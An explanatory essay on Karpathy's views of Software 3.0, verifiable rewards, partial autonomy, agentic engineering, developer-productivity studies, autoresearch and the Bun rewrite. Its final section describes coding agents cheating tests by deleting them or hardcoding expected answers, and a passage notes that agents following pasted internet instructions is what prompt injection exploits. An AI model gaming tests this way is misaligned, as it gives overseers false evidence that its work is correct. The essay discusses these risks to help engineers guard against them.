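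The harder part is changing the instructions themselves. Agents could not easily follow instructions to "click" at the time, so Vercel, the hosting company, was replacing each one with a command that an agent could run. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, serves the same purpose. Karpathy said that LLMs could already click through websites, but that this was still fairly expensive and much harder for them.

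Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested one form of this advice in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files for agents. Each agent tried the tasks without a file, with the developers' file and with a file written by an LLM. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the LLM's files lowered it by 2%, but both differences may be due to chance. The LLM's files also raised costs by 23%. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which made them explore and test more. General overviews of the project didn't help. The researchers recommend writing down only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's ordinary documentation, such as an unusual convention.

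*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* cites another study, of OpenAI's Codex agents, that did find savings in time and tokens. Together, the findings suggest that extra text for agents helps little when they can already find the information. They don't contradict Karpathy's complaint about documentation that says "click", because there the agent lacked an easy way to act.

### Specify or verify

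In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) offered an explanation for jagged intelligence that November. He imagined someone in the 1980s trying to predict which jobs computers would take over. The best clue would have been whether a person could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping, because "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify." But "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify," he wrote, so the best clue for trained programs is whether a computer can check the result.

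The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, gets an automatic score for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Karpathy says the task must meet three conditions:

- **Resettable:** the model can start a new attempt from the same point.
- **Efficient:** it can make a great many attempts.
- **Rewardable:** an automatic process can score each one.

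Fixing a bug in a program with good tests meets all three conditions. The computer can restore the original files and run the tests after each of the model's thousands of attempts. Planning a company's strategy fails all three, because the company can't repeat the year, gets few attempts, and may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Models should therefore improve quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at strategy, creative work and common sense, where they have to rely on imitating people or on skills carried over from other training.

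An automatic score measures only what somebody thought to check. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maximizing the time people spend watching videos, which is easy to measure but may not be good for them. Similarly, the agents that Wu and colleagues tested often wrote code that worked but was insecure. According to an O'Reilly commentary, verification might be harder than training the models.

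The theory also doesn't fit Karpathy's favorite examples well. Models failed to count the r's in "strawberry" and to compare 9.11 with 9.9, even though these tasks are about as verifiable as a task can be, because a three-line program can do either one.

Karpathy refined his view in the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview to account for this. He said that a model's ability at a task depends on "some kind of combination" of the task being verifiable and the laboratories caring about it. Laboratories build practice environments for work that customers will pay for, such as programming, and few customers pay for letter counting. He also gave the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He believes this was because somebody at OpenAI added a large amount of chess data, rather than because the model had become more capable in general.

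The refined theory fits the examples better but is harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what a laboratory trained on. If a model fails at a verifiable task, one can always say that nobody cared about that task. In another 2026 post, quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which gets simple questions wrong, with OpenAI's paid Codex model, which can spend an hour restructuring a codebase. He credits Codex's progress partly to verifiable rewards. But Willison notes that the voice mode runs on a model from the GPT-4o era, so its age may explain much of the gap. Karpathy (2026) wrote after the interview that he was "Still not 100% satisfied" with his explanation.

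Karpathy doesn't think unverifiable work is safe from automation. He told the interviewer that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. Several LLMs could judge a piece of writing, for example. That would extend the method, though the score would be only as reliable as the judges.

### Apps that a prompt can replace

In the April 2026 interview, Karpathy also gave two examples of Software 3.0 replacing code. The first is an installer. Programmers usually distribute a script of exact commands, which grows complicated because it must cover many kinds of computer. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, instead offered a block of text for users to paste into an agent they already have. (The name comes from the corrected transcript in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*.) That agent examines the computer, follows the instructions and fixes problems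 as they come up. Karpathy said the programmer's question becomes "what is the piece of text to copy-paste to your agent?"

The method handles unusual computers better than a script, but it is less predictable, since two runs may take different steps. It also relies on an agent following instructions from the internet, which is the behavior that prompt injection exploits. Scripts from the internet can be malicious too, but a cautious user can read one first and know which commands it will run.

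The second example is MenuGen, an app that Karpathy concluded "shouldn't exist." He saw that someone could give Gemini a photograph of a menu, ask it to overlay the dishes using Nano Banana, Google's image model, and get back the same photograph with a picture of each dish drawn in.

The prompt does replace what MenuGen did for a diner, but someone still has to run the accounts, billing and servers, and that is now Google. The example also favors the prompt because a slightly wrong picture of a dumpling does a diner little harm. MenuGen's payment code could not have allowed small errors like that, because a customer's balance has to be exactly right every time.

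### What the version numbers get wrong

Karpathy said he meant the version numbers only to mark separate categories of software, though they suggest that each version replaces the last. He had encouraged that reading himself. According to Wang, his slides showed the three kinds of software side by side but also described Software 3.0 as "eating" the other two. When a commenter objected that they are extra tools rather than replacements, Karpathy agreed and called the numbering "a bit confusing", according to Frontpage's copy of the thread.

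The work of coding agents supports the commenter. An agent is Software 3.0, since people direct it in English, but it mostly produces Software 1.0. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that its engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If prompts were simply replacing code, we would expect less of it. Code remains useful because, once written, it takes little compute to run and does the same thing each time. Willison argued in November 2026 that even illustrations are more useful when an AI makes them by writing code than when they come from a dedicated image model.

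Wang has long preferred the formula "1+2=3", in which Software 3.0 combines ordinary code with neural networks. Karpathy has moved closer to this view. In his post after the interview, he described the logic of future products as split across all three kinds of software.

In the interview he also speculated about a much more radical design, a computer that takes in raw video and sound and draws an interface suited to that moment. Neural networks would do most of the computing, and the conventional processor would be used for tasks that need exact results. He expected this to arrive piece by piece.

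Researchers have built early pieces of this. In *NeuralOS* (2025), one network uses the user's mouse and keyboard input to track what a desktop computer is doing, and another draws the next screen. For *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues trained a video model on about 1,100 hours of recorded terminal sessions. Given a first screen and a description of what the user types, the model draws the screens that should follow, without running the commands.

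The text is readable and the screens look right over short stretches, but the model scored only 4% on arithmetic problems. More explicit prompts raised the score to 83%, which Zhuge and colleagues took as a sign that the model is good at drawing what it is told to draw rather than at calculating.

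## Partial autonomy: how much the model does and how people check it

Karpathy spent the second half of his June 2025 talk on products that use LLMs despite their weaknesses. He recommended partial autonomy, in which the model does part of a task while a person directs it and checks the result. His main example was Cursor. He said that pasting code into ChatGPT and copying the answers back, instead of using Cursor, was like working directly with an operating system when there is an application for the job.

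Cursor collects the files that matter for a request and puts them in the model's context window. It coordinates several models, including one that helps search the project, one that answers the request and one that applies the changes. It colors the diffs green and red, and the programmer accepts or rejects each one with a keystroke. The programmer can still do everything by hand.

Karpathy called Cursor's other main feature the autonomy slider, a set of commands that lets the user choose how much the model does before a person checks the work. At the low end, Cursor only suggests how to finish what the programmer is typing. Separate shortcuts let the model rewrite a selected passage, the whole file, or anything in the project. Perplexity, an AI search product, similarly offers a quick search, a longer one, and "deep research" that takes about ten minutes. Perplexity cites its sources so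 that users can check the answer.

Most software has no equivalent of a diff. Karpathy asked what one would look like in Photoshop, where a model might alter a thousand details of a picture at once. He had a similar concern about teaching, because a student who asks ChatGPT to teach them physics gets a lesson that nobody has checked and that may wander. He preferred two apps, one in which a teacher creates a course with AI and another that takes students through it, so that the teacher can inspect the course before any student sees it.

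### Why checking sets the pace

In all these products the model generates and the person verifies, and Karpathy wanted that cycle to run as fast as possible. One way to speed it up is to make checking easier, for example by showing people pictures instead of text. The other is to keep the AI "on the leash". A 1,000-line diff was no use to him however quickly it arrived, because he still had to check it for bugs and security problems.

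As an illustration, with numbers that are not Karpathy's, suppose a change takes 10 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check. If a model writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11, so the job is less than twice as fast. Even if the model wrote it instantly, checking would still take 10 minutes. And if the programmer needs 19 minutes to check the code because they didn't write it, the total is 20 minutes again.

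Karpathy therefore worked in small steps, on one concrete thing at a time. He also advised spending longer on the prompt, since a vague request often produces something that fails the check, and the programmer then has to prompt and check again. The drawback of small steps is that the programmer can never leave the agent alone for long.

### The lesson from self-driving cars

Karpathy's caution came partly from his experience with self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at what is now Waymo took him around Palo Alto in one for about 30 minutes, and nobody had to intervene. He thought self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later he still called it unsolved, because Waymo's cars looked driverless but often relied on people helping remotely. One of his slides, which Wang reproduces, reads "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a product has to work in every case, while one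 working case is enough for a demo.

A second made-up calculation shows how large that gap can be. If a task has 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 succeed only about 37% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 99.9% raises the overall rate to about 90%. If each step still succeeded 99% of the time but a person checked the work after every ten steps, each batch would be right about 90% of the time, and a failure would mean redoing ten steps instead of a hundred.

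Karpathy expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He wanted companies to build fewer demos of autonomous robots and more Iron Man suits, which strengthen the person inside but can also fly by themselves. He expected the slider to move gradually toward autonomy over the decade.

The comparison with driving is too pessimistic about code in one respect. A coding agent can run the program, see the error and try again, so a failed step doesn't have to ruin the task, whereas a collision can't be undone. This may be one reason coding agents improved faster than Karpathy expected.

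### From nanochat to agentic engineering

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small ChatGPT-style model for around $100. According to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of ‘Vibe Coding’ Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It*, he wrote almost all of it by hand, with only autocomplete to help. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". In an interview that Willison (2026) quotes in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, he explained that agents were good at routine code but kept mistaking nanochat's unusual code for the more typical code in their training data.

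Two months later he had changed his mind. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. At the end of December, Business Today (2025) quoted him saying he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

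The Decoder exaggerates the reversal by contrasting this with another remark Karpathy made in October, that agents "just don't work". As Willison pointed out at the time, Karpathy was talking about agents that could replace an employee. His complaint about nanochat is a fairer comparison because it concerned the same kind of tool. Other programmers noticed the change too. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates it to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and describes a programmer with almost four decades of experience who wrote a last line of code by hand in late 2025.

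On 4 February 2026 Karpathy proposed calling the new way of working "agentic engineering", his favorite at the time among the names people had tried. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces his post in full. He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time programmers direct agents that write the code instead of writing it themselves, and "engineering" because doing this well takes skill that people can learn. The aim is to gain speed "without any compromise on the quality of the software".

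In his April interview, Karpathy contrasted agentic engineering with vibe coding, which lets anyone make software. Agentic engineering maintains professional standards, so engineers remain responsible for any security hole, whoever wrote the code. To hire for this skill, he would ask candidates to build a secure Twitter clone with agents, and he would then have ten Codex agents try to break it.

### Whether developers are faster

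Reports like Karpathy's need outside evidence, because programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster.

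That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it can't settle whether agents have worked since December. METR started a follow-up, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that it was difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. The developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, and both groups' intervals include no effect.

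These estimates are probably too low, because the study loses the developers who gain most from AI if they refuse to work without it. METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

Surveys don't solve the problem. METR (2026) published one in May and warned that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

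Faster programmers don't necessarily make a faster team either. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, argues that requirements, review and testing still slow teams down, which is the 20-minutes-to-11 problem on a larger scale. Dubach cites research by DORA, a program that studies software delivery, linking AI use to both more frequent delivery and more instability. Both would be expected if teams released more code without doing more checking.

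### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published a project that takes the person almost entirely out of the cycle. As Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, an agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model:

1. The agent edits the training code, which is all in one file.
2. The computer trains a model with that code for exactly five minutes.
3. A separate file, which the agent must not change, scores how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.
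4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The person writes only the agent's instructions, in plain English. So the project involves all three of Karpathy's kinds of software, with English instructions directing changes to ordinary code that trains a neural network.

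Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The project's own records support this. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long a machine with eight Nvidia chips takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. On 9 March the agent's changes cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

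Out of 700 changes, some will look good by luck. When Karpathy ran the previous record's code seven times, three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. But the agent's version averaged higher over five runs than the best of those seven. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had experimented on, so they were probably real improvements.

The record just before this one came from switching to a different training dataset, which a contributor had suggested after Karpathy tried several others without success. That change cut the time by 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 improvements combined. The agent couldn't have found it in the public version of autoresearch, where it isn't allowed to change the file that prepares the data.

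Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to tune models automatically. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because an LLM can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The critics are right that the loop isn't new, but the changes now come from a model that can read research papers, whereas AutoML mostly relied on random variation.

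Karpathy thinks agents can do the same for any measure that takes few resources to evaluate, which repeats his argument about verifiability. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried it on Liquid, a 20-year-old program that builds web pages from templates. Around 120 experiments made it 53% faster on a benchmark. Willison credits this partly to Liquid's 974 existing tests, which could immediately show whether a faster version had broken something.

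### What human checking now consists of

Karpathy's advice is hard to reconcile with how he describes his own work. The written summary of his April interview lists inspecting diffs as one of an agentic engineer's duties. A model drafted that summary, and Karpathy read it before posting it on his blog. But in the interview, he said that since December he had kept asking for more code, that it had kept coming out fine, and that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected it.

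Someone who never corrects an agent may be reading its code carefully and finding nothing wrong, or may have stopped reading carefully. Karpathy doesn't say which is true of him. In January he wrote that anyone with code they care about should watch agents "like a hawk", because the agents' mistakes had become subtle conceptual errors. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In April he said looking at agents' code sometimes gave him "a heart attack", because it could be bloated and brittle even when it worked.

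Most of the checking Karpathy describes now happens before or after the code is written. Beforehand, he works out a detailed specification with the agent, which is when someone could prevent a mistake like MenuGen's payment bug. Afterwards, tests check the finished program or other agents try to break it, as in his hiring exercise. This division of work is sensible, but it relies on the engineer knowing what to specify. Karpathy likes the saying that "you can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding". He also admits that his ability to write code by hand is fading. Engineers who neither write code nor read much of it may find it hard to keep that understanding, and he hasn't explained how they would.

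Karpathy requires nanochat's contributors to declare any part that an LLM largely wrote and that they didn't write themselves or don't fully understand. They can submit unread code if they declare it, and Karpathy can then decide whether to look more closely.

### Whether tests can replace reading

The best case for tests is the rewriting of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervising Claude by himself. He was tired of worrying about crashes, many of them caused by mistakes in handling memory. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before a program can run, so it acts as another automatic check.

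Sumner would have had to read almost 50,000 lines a day to get through that much code in 11 days. He relied on other checks. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes the rewrite as mechanical and driven by Bun's test suite, and Willison (2026) mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the work. Perhaps no person read most of the code, as in vibe coding, but Sumner had far more evidence that it worked than a quick look at the screen would have given him.

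Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026. Willison found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this claim. Sumner wrote that startup became 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so the company had a strong incentive to publicize a success. The fact that few users noticed a change is also poor evidence about rare bugs or security holes.

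Bun was also an unusually suitable project because the old program already defined the right behavior, so its tests could catch most departures from it. A new product has no old version to compare with, and its tests can miss problems nobody thought to check for, as the security studies of vibe-coded software found.

Tests are also useless if the agent cheats. An agent told to make a failing test pass can fix the bug, but it can also delete the test or write code that returns the expected answer only in that case. If one agent cheated in 1% of runs and another in half of them, a test suite good enough for the first could be nearly worthless for the second.

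Even at a rate of 1%, the agent would cheat in about seven of 700 experiments, and those runs might well have some of the best scores. Engineers who don't usually read the code can protect themselves by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, hiding some of the tests from it, and reading the diff whenever a result looks surprisingly good.
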